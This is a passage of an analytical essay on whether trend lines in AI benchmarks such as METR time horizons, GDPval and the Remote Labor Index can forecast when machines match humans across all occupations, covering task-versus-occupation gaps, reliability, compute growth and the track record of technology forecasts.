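### Which systems belong on the line

The trend also depends on which programs are included. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected that METR left out chess and Go programs, which already played better than people in games that can last hours. Adding them at the top left of METR's chart would have flattened the line. Suppose a game of chess counts as a two-hour task. Task length then rose from two hours, when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 2.6 doublings in 29 years, or about eleven years per doubling.

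The post's author also objected that METR had fitted one trend line to two kinds of model. The author argued that ordinary language models had stalled at tasks of a few minutes around 2023, and that reasoning models then continued the rise by a different method. One reader replied that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither a reasoning model, had reached 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. So ordinary models had kept improving, though the post's author thought the improvement was much slower.

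The author didn't consider the point about games decisive. METR was studying software tasks, and reasoning models are far more general than even the most flexible game-playing programs. These are good reasons to leave Deep Blue, which could only play chess, off a trend line for what general-purpose models can do in software. But someone who wants a line for all human work would have to explain why chess doesn't count and programming does.

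In 2026, the author added a note at the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" The author didn't specify what was wrong. In the post, the author had doubted that the trend supported predictions of very early human-level AI, and in the discussion below it had said that progress seemed to be slowing and that METR's results would be persuasive if they held up. The note therefore probably means that progress was faster than the author expected. That counts against the author's doubts about the pace, but it can't show that the slope is independent of the systems METR chose, because adding Deep Blue would still flatten the line just as much.

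### Reporting every defensible window

Since several windows usually have a reasonable case, a forecaster should settle on a list of them in advance and publish the crossing date for each. For METR's series, with a working year of 2,000 hours as an illustrative threshold and Claude Opus 4.6 as the starting point, the results would be:

| Data from | Reason for the window | Line reaches a working year |
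|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Uses the whole series | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | Starts with GPT-4, using only the new tasks | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | Covers the rise of reasoning models | Late 2027 |

The dates span a little over two years, about twice the spread for a working month, because the lines keep moving apart. This spread is not a prediction interval, since all three dates depend on the same uncertain starting point and on growth staying exponential. A forecaster need not average the dates, and one who finds the case for 2024 strongest can give that date the most weight, provided that readers can see the other two and the reasons for discounting them. For the invented list, a forecaster following the same practice would publish the whole range from 2049 to 2081.

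## From tasks to whole occupations

A working year of 2,000 hours was only an illustrative threshold for METR's series. An AI system that could complete half of the software tasks that take a person a year would be extraordinary, but METR's data doesn't show that it could also run a nursery or rewire a house. This gap between tasks and occupations is the main problem for the Threshold premise.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 18,786 tasks, or roughly twenty for each occupation. If every occupation had exactly twenty tasks, and machines matched humans on a random 90% of all tasks, they would match humans on every task in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of occupations. The figure would be 36% if machines matched humans on 95% of tasks, and 82% if they did so on 99%.

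The unmatched tasks probably aren't spread randomly across occupations. If they were all in the same 10% of occupations, such as those that depend on skilled hands, machines would match every task in the other 90%. If every occupation had two unmatched tasks, machines wouldn't fully match any occupation. A value of 90% on the axis could therefore mean that machines fully match anywhere from zero to 90% of occupations.

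A list of tasks can make an occupation look easier or harder to automate than it is. Stuart Elliott's *Anticipating a Luddite Revival* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2014) notes that a receptionist needs enough common sense to answer an unexpected request, which a list of duties easily leaves out. It also points out that the cotton gin removed seeds from cotton without copying the finger movements of the people who had done it by hand.

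Software alone also cannot do many of the tasks on the list. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 judge on which tasks a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and it ruled out 37% of them, many because they are mainly physical. Even a system that matched experts at everything they do on a computer would not be able to do most jobs in full, because computer use is only one of many tasks in most jobs, according to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

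### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and a machine succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete the job 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

Real steps are rarely independent. A machine that misreads the client's request may fail all ten steps of one job in ten and complete the other nine jobs, for an overall success rate of 90%. At the other extreme, ten jobs might each fail at a different step, so that every step has a 90% success rate but no job is finished. The 35% figure for independent steps lies between these limits, and we can't work out where a real job falls from the success rates of its separate steps.

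Workers can also repair their mistakes. If a machine detects and fixes 80% of its errors before they do harm, its effective success rate at each step rises from 90% to 98%, and its success rate on the whole job rises from 35% to 82%. Checking its own work can therefore help a machine more than a modest improvement in the work itself.

Measurements on longer tasks suggest that the calculation assuming independence is often too pessimistic. Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%. If the longer task were ten independent copies of the shorter one, the rate would fall to 0.6%. On METR's software tasks, the decline is about four times as steep when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), but that would still leave a success rate of 34%.

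Reliability is still a significant problem despite these results. The models in the survey by Mertens and colleagues had to answer in at most 700 words, whether the task would take a person an hour or a week, so a longer task didn't necessarily require many more steps from the model. The best models reached 60% success on tasks of about 1.5 hours by the second quarter of 2024, but through the third quarter of 2025 they never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes. A threshold based on task length is therefore incomplete without the success rate the job requires.

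### Elliott's comparison of abilities

Elliott tried to cover the whole workforce. He reviewed articles from an AI magazine and a robotics magazine, published between 2003 and 2012, and recorded what the systems they described could do in language, reasoning, vision and movement. Some systems answered Jeopardy questions or made decisions about insurance applications. Others drove in traffic, or fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment.

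O\*NET rates how much of each ability an occupation requires on a seven-point scale, with example tasks at levels 2, 4 and 6. Elliott compared the research systems with those examples and judged the systems to be at about level 4 in all four areas. Roughly 81% of American jobs required no more than that. He concluded that technology could replace workers in about 80% of current jobs over the next few decades (the next two, according to the magazine's introduction to the article). He didn't predict 80% unemployment, because the other occupations could in principle expand, though he doubted that most people could retrain for them.

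Unlike later methods, this one has the advantage of including physical work and weighting occupations by how many people they employ. Elliott also used the highest rating within each group of abilities, so a single demanding ability was enough to put an occupation out of reach. But he combined abilities from different systems, and no single system had them all. Published demonstrations also show that a system can do something, but not how often it fails. A robot that can bring someone a drink in one apartment may be useless in a busy hospital.

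Elliott's two decades run from 2014 to 2034, so he could still be right about the share. But his order of exposure already looks doubtful, in roughly the way Moravec's paradox would have suggested. He expected health care, education, science, engineering and law to be less exposed because they often require more language and reasoning than the research systems had. Language models now do nearly as well on text-based tasks in education (61%) as in sales (63%), which he considered exposed, and slightly better on those of healthcare practitioners (65%). His exposed group also included construction, maintenance and food service, but robots fail at most household tasks in the 2026 AI Index.

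### GDPval and the meaning of parity

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared finished work directly. The researchers chose 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, selecting those with the highest total pay among occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation or an investigator's report. Each task took an expert about seven hours on average.

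For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request, looked at unlabelled results from humans and AI models, and ranked them. A comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which result came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's own models had improved "roughly linearly". In their cost analysis, the win rate was 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 39.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a gain of about 21 percentage points a year. A straight line through those two points reaches 46% in December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value”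 benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 won 50% of comparisons outright and tied another 21%, while the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%. So progress was well ahead of the line within four months. The Pro model's combined 74% was the highest score they found in February 2026, and newer models may have passed it.

On this axis, the natural threshold is around 50%, because an expert would win about half the time against an equally good colleague. But a model can pass that threshold and still make mistakes that would get an employee dismissed. GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, and graders classed about 3% of those losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is nearly 2% of everything it produced. At that rate, a worker who completed one such task every working day would make four or five catastrophic mistakes a year. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't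 report a comparable rate for the human experts, so we can't tell how much worse this is.

The need to check the work also absorbs most of the gain. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, but consider what happens if an expert reviews its result and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough:

| Model's win rate | Model's time | Review | Expected time redoing the task | Total | Speed-up |
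|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 4.5 minutes | 109 minutes | 246 minutes | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 74% | 4.5 minutes | 109 minutes | 105 minutes | 219 minutes | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 4.5 minutes | 109 minutes | 0 minutes | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

The first row follows the paper's calculation, in which the unaided expert takes 404 minutes. The other rows change only the win rate. Experts would probably learn to review more quickly, but as long as somebody has to check every result, the machine hasn't taken over the occupation.

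GDPval also leaves out the work of figuring out what needs to be done. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees who know the firm often supply that context without noticing.

### Thousands of text-based tasks

Mertens and colleagues covered many more occupations, with shorter and simpler tests. They kept the 11,768 O\*NET tasks that passed GPT-4's screening. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing everything needed for an answer. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. The researchers gave each example to five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

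The raters were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that the example was realistic, then scored the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because raters failed attention checks or showed other signs of careless work.

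| Standard | Share of answers, all models | Projected success rate by 2030, best models |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88% to 97% |
| Average worker or better | 49.7% | 85% to 96% |
| Superior to an average worker | 27% | 78% to 91% |

The present score can fall by more than half depending on which standard is used. Full automation of labour means beating human workers, so the standard in the last row is the closest to it. The averages in the middle column include small and old models, so they understate what the best models could do.

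The projected trend is a straight line in log-odds. We can reproduce its general shape from two rounded success rates for tasks of about 1.5 hours, 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A straight line through the percentages rises eight points a year and reaches 100% in 2029, while one through the log-odds reaches 93% in mid-2030 and 99% in 2036. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success at average-worker quality around 2035. They regard their projections as an upper bound because they assume progress continues at its recent pace.

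They also calculated that the time horizon, the length of task at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months. The doubling was this fast partly because success depends so little on task length in their data. If the success rate is almost the same for one-hour and ten-hour tasks, a tiny improvement moves the time horizon from one hour to ten. They therefore preferred to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

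The models' success rate was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest in legal work, at 49.8%. This doesn't mean computers are closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers, because the survey tested only the written parts of a mechanic's job, which are probably easier than a lawyer's and matter less to the job. The models also never had to open a file, ask a customer a question or find missing information, so even a forecast of 97% success in 2030 would apply only to self-contained writing tasks.

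### Complete freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whole jobs. They collected 240 projects, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. Most were real commissions that freelancers had completed on Upwork. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

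In February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74%, the best score on these projects was 4%. Both tests cover paid digital work, but the projects are longer and rely much more on images, sound and specialised software, so combining tasks isn't the only possible cause of the gap. Still, the GDPval score was a very poor measure of how well AI could do remote work in general.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) gives this result as 16.1% and dates it to July. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, and the next model scored 21.3%.

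Better testing explains part of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, so Brand and Burnham thought the original scores probably understated the agents' abilities. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each result until the first had improved it. With such checking, failures at separate steps need not ruin a whole project.

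According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. At its average growth rate since launch, the score would reach 90% in February 2027. A straight line in log-odds through the first and latest scores reaches 90% in August 2027, and a straight line in percentage points reaches it in early 2028. These dates are only about a year apart, so they are useful evidence that machines may soon do most projects of this type. They don't give a date for remote work as a whole, because the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work that requires conversation with a client.

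The Center for AI Safety also found that the models' success rate didn't fall on jobs that took people longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. A time horizon would therefore be a poor threshold for this work, even if it describes software engineering well.

### Parity without large economic effects

GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts on GDPval, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* noted in February 2026 that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI's explanation was that benchmarks consist of clean, self-contained tasks, and that once AI can do these, the untested parts of a job become the bottleneck. For example, if a model writes better interview questions than a podcast's hosts, the hosts' value shifts to asking good follow-up questions during the conversation.

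The opposing explanation is that adoption lags behind capability. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and Elliott observed that even electronic invoicing can take decades. Firms have to reorganise work, satisfy regulators and connect AI systems to their records, which can delay adoption even when the systems are already good enough.

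Slow adoption would not change the date when the trend line crosses the threshold, because full automation of labour doesn't depend on adoption. If computers lacked some of the capability an occupation needs, the threshold would be too low and the predicted date too early.

One way to separate the explanations is to remove the barriers to adoption and see whether AI can do the work. Epoch AI's article describes such a test on three tasks from the job. An AI agent rebuilt an interactive economic model as a website, but its results were wrong. Another model wrote a newsletter article with so many small errors that, after about forty comments, the writer preferred to start again. A third agent copied an article onto a publishing platform but invented the footnotes. The writer gave even odds that AI would do the first task by late 2027, the second by around the end of 2028 and the third by mid-2028,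 and expected the job itself to last several years longer.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models on real work at Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee. Reluctant managers and outdated computer systems cannot explain these failures, so they are good evidence that the models lack the necessary capabilities. However, a single organisation chose the tasks and judged the results, and other firms may have work that suits AI better.

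Clients on freelance markets can adopt AI simply by not posting a job. Upwork acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. This suggests that AI can already do many small, self-contained jobs, and that this ability may be less visible in ordinary firms because they adopt AI more slowly.

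But the effect was modest over a longer period. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours, so AI also creates some work for freelancers. Adoption lag seems to explain more about small jobs, and missing capability more about large ones.

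Researchers could get better evidence by following firms that keep using the same model. If adoption is the obstacle, output per worker should keep rising as the firms reorganise. If capability is the obstacle, the gains should level off until a better model arrives. Researchers could also compare new firms built around AI with established competitors. If the new firms still need about as many people for the same output, old habits and computer systems can't be the main problem.

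### A threshold for all occupations

Some thresholds are good enough for narrower claims, though not for claims about electricians or nurses. A GDPval score well above 50% supports the claim that experts usually prefer AI's work on clearly specified office tasks. A score of 90% on the freelance projects would support a claim about similar digital commissions, especially if evaluators also measured how often a second human freelancer would succeed.

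A test of whether computers match humans in every occupation has to include physical work and last long enough for unexpected problems to arise. The machine should work with the information an employee would have, fail no more often than competent employees, and cost less than they do. Rare, expensive failures need a separate limit, because an average score can hide them.

Checking that limit requires a lot of data. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, and a machine that succeeded on all 30 could still have a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. An occupation in which one serious error in a thousand is too many would require about 3,000.

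The trend line should then plot the score in the occupation where machines do worst, because their average could pass 95% while they were still very bad at plumbing. A forecaster might reasonably include only the occupations that employ 95% of workers, so that one unusual job can't decide the result, but would have to state this in the conclusion. No one has a long series of such scores. In many physical occupations, they would probably have stayed near zero for decades, leaving a straight line with almost no slope to extend.

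## Whether the past rate will continue

People who extend a trend line usually argue either that it has been steady for years or that whatever produced it will keep growing. Todd made the second argument in 2025, when he bet that METR's time horizons would probably stay on trend until 2028 because he expected investment in computing power and research on algorithms to increase at least until then. He expected progress to slow if AI could not do AI research by about 2030.

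If we know what causes a trend, we can ask how long each cause can keep growing. We can't infer an end date from past steadiness alone, but we can use a rule of thumb called the Lindy effect to estimate the chance that the trend will continue. If we look at a trend at a random moment in its life and it has already lasted *a* years, the chance that it will last at least another *T* years is *a*/(*a* + *T*). METR's series starts in 2019, so *a* is about seven, which gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 26% chance of lasting another twenty. But the rule assumes that we look at a random moment, and people tend to notice a trend when it is growing unusually fast, which may be close to its end.

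### The causes of recent progress

Computing power is the easiest cause to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. By comparison, mobile phone adoption grew twofold a year at its peak in the 1980s, and genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*

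The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers can outgrow the market for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic will grow about fourfold in 2026. If these developers kept growing fourfold a year and the world total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. From about 2028, they could then grow no faster than the whole industry.

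Spending can't keep growing at its present pace for long either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030. OpenAI's revenue has kept up so far, rising from an annualized $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The large cloud companies are closer to their limits. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need to use savings, borrow or sell new shares to keep expanding as quickly.

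Better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate this gain at about 3.5-fold a year, close to the half an order of magnitude that Aschenbrenner assumed. Nobody has identified a date when this gain must stop, but researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips.

Research effort can probably grow for several more years. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds no hard limit on hiring before 2033. If the same staffing trends continued, OpenAI would have 32 billion employees in July 2047, about four times the number of people alive today, so growth must slow well before then.

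Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy can all stay on trend until 2030, while *Slowdown After 2028* expects growth in training computation to slow two years earlier. These causes therefore give fairly strong reason to expect the trend to continue until about 2028, but much weaker reason after 2030. A forecaster can't justify a crossing date in the 2040s by assuming that they will keep growing at their present rates.

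### If computing power slows down

A slowdown in computing power would not necessarily slow AI progress by the same amount. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the relationship for METR's trend:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, so the rate of improvement depends on the computation available for experiments.
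3. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and computation both grew at roughly constant percentage rates.
4. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computation. If computation grows half as fast (on a logarithmic scale), the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would reach one-month tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay at an 80% success rate would be longer, at seven years, because the 80% time horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

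To test the model, the researchers compared small and large versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Versions within a family use the same algorithms but differ in computation. A single slope fitted both families well, with an *R*² of 0.91 after allowing for their different starting levels, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers didn't consider two families decisive evidence.

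METR's later results fit the model poorly. The doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019, but OpenAI's computing capacity and spending have grown at a fairly steady threefold a year since 2023. Something besides total computation must have grown faster, such as the share that developers spend on reinforcement learning. The model's dates also look late now. Even METR's slowest trend, extended from the level Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026, reaches a working month in early 2028. The general lesson is still useful, because a change in the trend in 2028 would affect the date of a distant threshold much more than that of a nearby one.

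### Schrittwieser's forecast

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made the case for simple extrapolation in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He thought people kept seeing current models make mistakes and concluding that progress had stalled, although measurements showed steady improvement. His main evidence was METR's time horizons and GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals. He predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 and that at least one would match experts across many industries before the end of 2026.

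On the charts he used, both predictions came true early. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, though the lower end of the interval was 5 hours. GPT-5.2 had already reached parity on GDPval in December 2025.

The two forecasts look less successful as descriptions of work. METR's 12-hour figure is for software tasks at a 50% success rate, and few employers would say that someone who fails half their assignments can work independently for a full day. In Hong's test in November 2026, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Schrittwieser was right that the lines would continue and that many people were underestimating them. But those two forecasts covered no more than fifteen months, and a third, that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027, is still open. Success over such a short period is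 weak evidence about a line that has to hold for decades.

### Is extrapolation too cautious or too bold?

Ege Erdil, who made the Nvidia forecasts, thinks extrapolation underestimates AI's progress on tasks it can't yet do. In his essay for Epoch AI, he accepted that past performance is often the better guide to how quickly AI will improve at tasks it already does with some competence. New abilities are harder to foresee. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which were prominent by 2025.

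Economic forecasts can also fail to account for what AI may later be able to do. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started with the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models might affect, assumed that automation would pay off for 23% of it, and applied an estimate of the savings. Erdil thought this estimate was reasonable for an improved version of existing models, but not for the AI that might exist ten years later.

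For tasks AI can't do at all, he preferred to reason from the human brain:

- The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ around 2023, so developers mainly lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.
- Evolution found such an algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by 2025.
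- If each tenfold increase between these amounts is equally likely to bring success, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives a chance of about 20%. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true figure should be well above 10% because engineers have options that evolution lacked.

This calculation also relies on a trend line, because it extrapolates the thousandfold increase. It treats each tenfold step as equally likely mainly because we don't know which steps are more likely. Still, Erdil's objection is strong for physical work. Robots' scores could stay near zero for decades and then rise quickly, as happened with image recognition, and no line through the early scores would predict the rise.

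Sceptics argue that a trend predicts nothing without an explanation of why it should continue. They give the example of a company whose growth, if extended far enough, would make it the entire world economy. We can dismiss that projection because we know that customers have limited money. We know much less about what might stop AI from improving, and an obstacle could exist even if we don't know of one.

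A trend line can have some predictive value without a causal account, although sceptics are right to doubt long extrapolations. How well such lines predict is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it on other technologies.

### How past technology forecasts turned out

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. They picked a past date, estimated the rate of improvement from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast the cost for up to twenty years after it. They repeated this for every possible date, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

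They modelled the logarithm of the cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock. With an ordinary trend line, the forecast assumes that costs will return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate, and the forecast starts from the latest cost instead of the line.

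If the forecaster uses *m* past changes to predict *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The *τ* term comes from future shocks. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which adds up every year and shrinks with more data. With five past changes, the sum is 1.2 one year ahead and 100 twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large for the twenty-year forecast.

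The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as those of the simple model. The main reason seems to be that good years and bad years each tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond added this correlation to the model, it matched the errors well at nearly all horizons.

So simple trends do have predictive value without a causal account of each technology. They also have wide margins. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable. For a rapidly improving one, their fitted line makes a typical shock about 0.8 times as large as the average yearly gain. Putting that ratio into their corrected formula gives these rough 90% margins, in years of average progress:

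| Forecast length | Six past yearly changes | Thirty past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | ±6 years | ±4 years |
| 10 years | ±11 years | ±7 years |
| 20 years | ±20 years | ±11 years |

Only the five-year forecast based on thirty years of data meets the standard of 90% probability within ten years. METR's series is much closer in length to the six-year column. Time horizons may be steadier than the costs of most technologies, which would narrow the margins, but seven years of data is too little to establish that they are.

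The choice of technologies also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which 13 to drop. The method was also tested on costs, which people can measure in dollars, whereas people often disagree about which unit an AI chart should use.

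Farmer and Lafond were more cautious about the growth of production. As an illustration, they extended the past growth trend of solar energy, which reached 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar energy is still far below that share, even though its cost has kept falling.

Knowing a plausible cause of a trend improves forecasts less than one might expect. Wright's law predicts costs from the total number of units made so far, while the generalized version of Moore's law that Farmer and Lafond used predicts them from time alone. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law did almost as well. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

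### Damped trends

Forecasting competitions test methods on a larger scale. The organisers give everyone the same past data, hide the later values, and score the forecasts against them. In these competitions, damped trends, which flatten gradually, often beat straight ones over longer horizons.

If the current yearly gain is *b*, a straight trend adds *b* every year. A damped trend adds *φb* in the first year, *φ*²*b* in the second, and so on, where *φ* is slightly below 1. Its total gain never exceeds *bφ*/(1 − *φ*), so it may never reach the threshold.

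The invented task list shows how much even slight damping matters. Suppose the forecast starts from the 60% recorded in 2020 and uses the slope of the full fit, 0.82 points a year:

| Fall in the gain each year | Machines match humans on the whole list |
|---|---|
| None | 2069 |
| 1% | 2087 |
| 2% | About 2270 |
| 3% | Never (the share levels off at 87%) |

Seven data points are too few to distinguish between these four rates. The competitions can't settle the matter either, because their data come mostly from business and economics and their horizons are much shorter than fifty years. Farmer and Lafond's tests slightly support damping, because progress at long horizons was a little slower than forecast. But the bias was not statistically significant up to eleven years ahead, and they had little data beyond that. Damping is a sensible default for a long forecast, although progress doesn't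 always slow down, and growth in computing sped up during the twentieth century.

### Moravec's hardware forecast

A trend can continue as predicted without bringing the expected result. Hans Moravec began forecasting when computers would match the brain in the 1970s, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced how his estimates had changed:

| Period | Operations a second needed | Expected availability |
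|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

In the late 1970s Hans Moravec was still optimistic. His article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that machines might achieve human equivalence by the next decade.

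The last estimate in the table comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). Moravec calculated that the retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec then extended the downward trend in the price of computation and concluded that a $1,000 machine would have this power in the 2020s.

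The hardware arrived roughly on time. Several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a figure of 2,500 trillion for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If such a chip costs $40,000, 100 trillion operations a second cost about $1,600. This comparison is generous to the forecast, because these are simple, low-precision operations and a chip is not a complete computer. Still, the forecast was impressively close for one made in the 1990s.

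Human-level AI didn't arrive with the hardware. Moravec argued, reasonably, that nobody would use expensive supercomputers to imitate a person when the machines could do valuable scientific work instead. He also argued that AI advances as quickly as AI researchers' computers get faster, and the success of deep learning on cheap graphics processors fits that view. He was closer to the truth than his adviser John McCarthy, who had thought that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

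But a computer as fast as a brain still has to learn what a brain knows. If that learning took as many operations as a brain performs in a person's first thirty years, Moravec's $1,000 machine would need thirty years to do it, even with a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. His threshold was the computing power needed to run a human-level mind, and he had no trend line for the work of creating one. The threshold itself was also uncertain. Drum's later figure for the brain is 100 to 500 times as high, which would take another 13 to 18 years to reach if computing power doubles every two years. Moravec's forecast failed on Threshold, although Continuation held.

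### What could bend the line

The most important reason to expect faster progress is that AI might speed up AI research. METR's examination of Anthropic has already suggested this, as it attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to its use of AI. How far the effect can go depends on what limits research. In an extension of their model, Whitfill and colleagues let the growth of algorithmic efficiency depend on both experiments and labour:

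growth in efficiency ∝ (1 − *α*) × growth in computation for experiments + *α* × growth in research labour.

If *α* is zero, as in their main forecast, even a million extra AI researchers would make no difference, because the supply of chips would limit research. If *α* is one half and both inputs had been growing at the same rate, doubling the growth rate of labour would make algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. Better algorithms could then provide more research labour, and progress could accelerate even if computing power grew no faster. Nobody knows the value of *α*, and it may change as AI systems learn to design more informative experiments.

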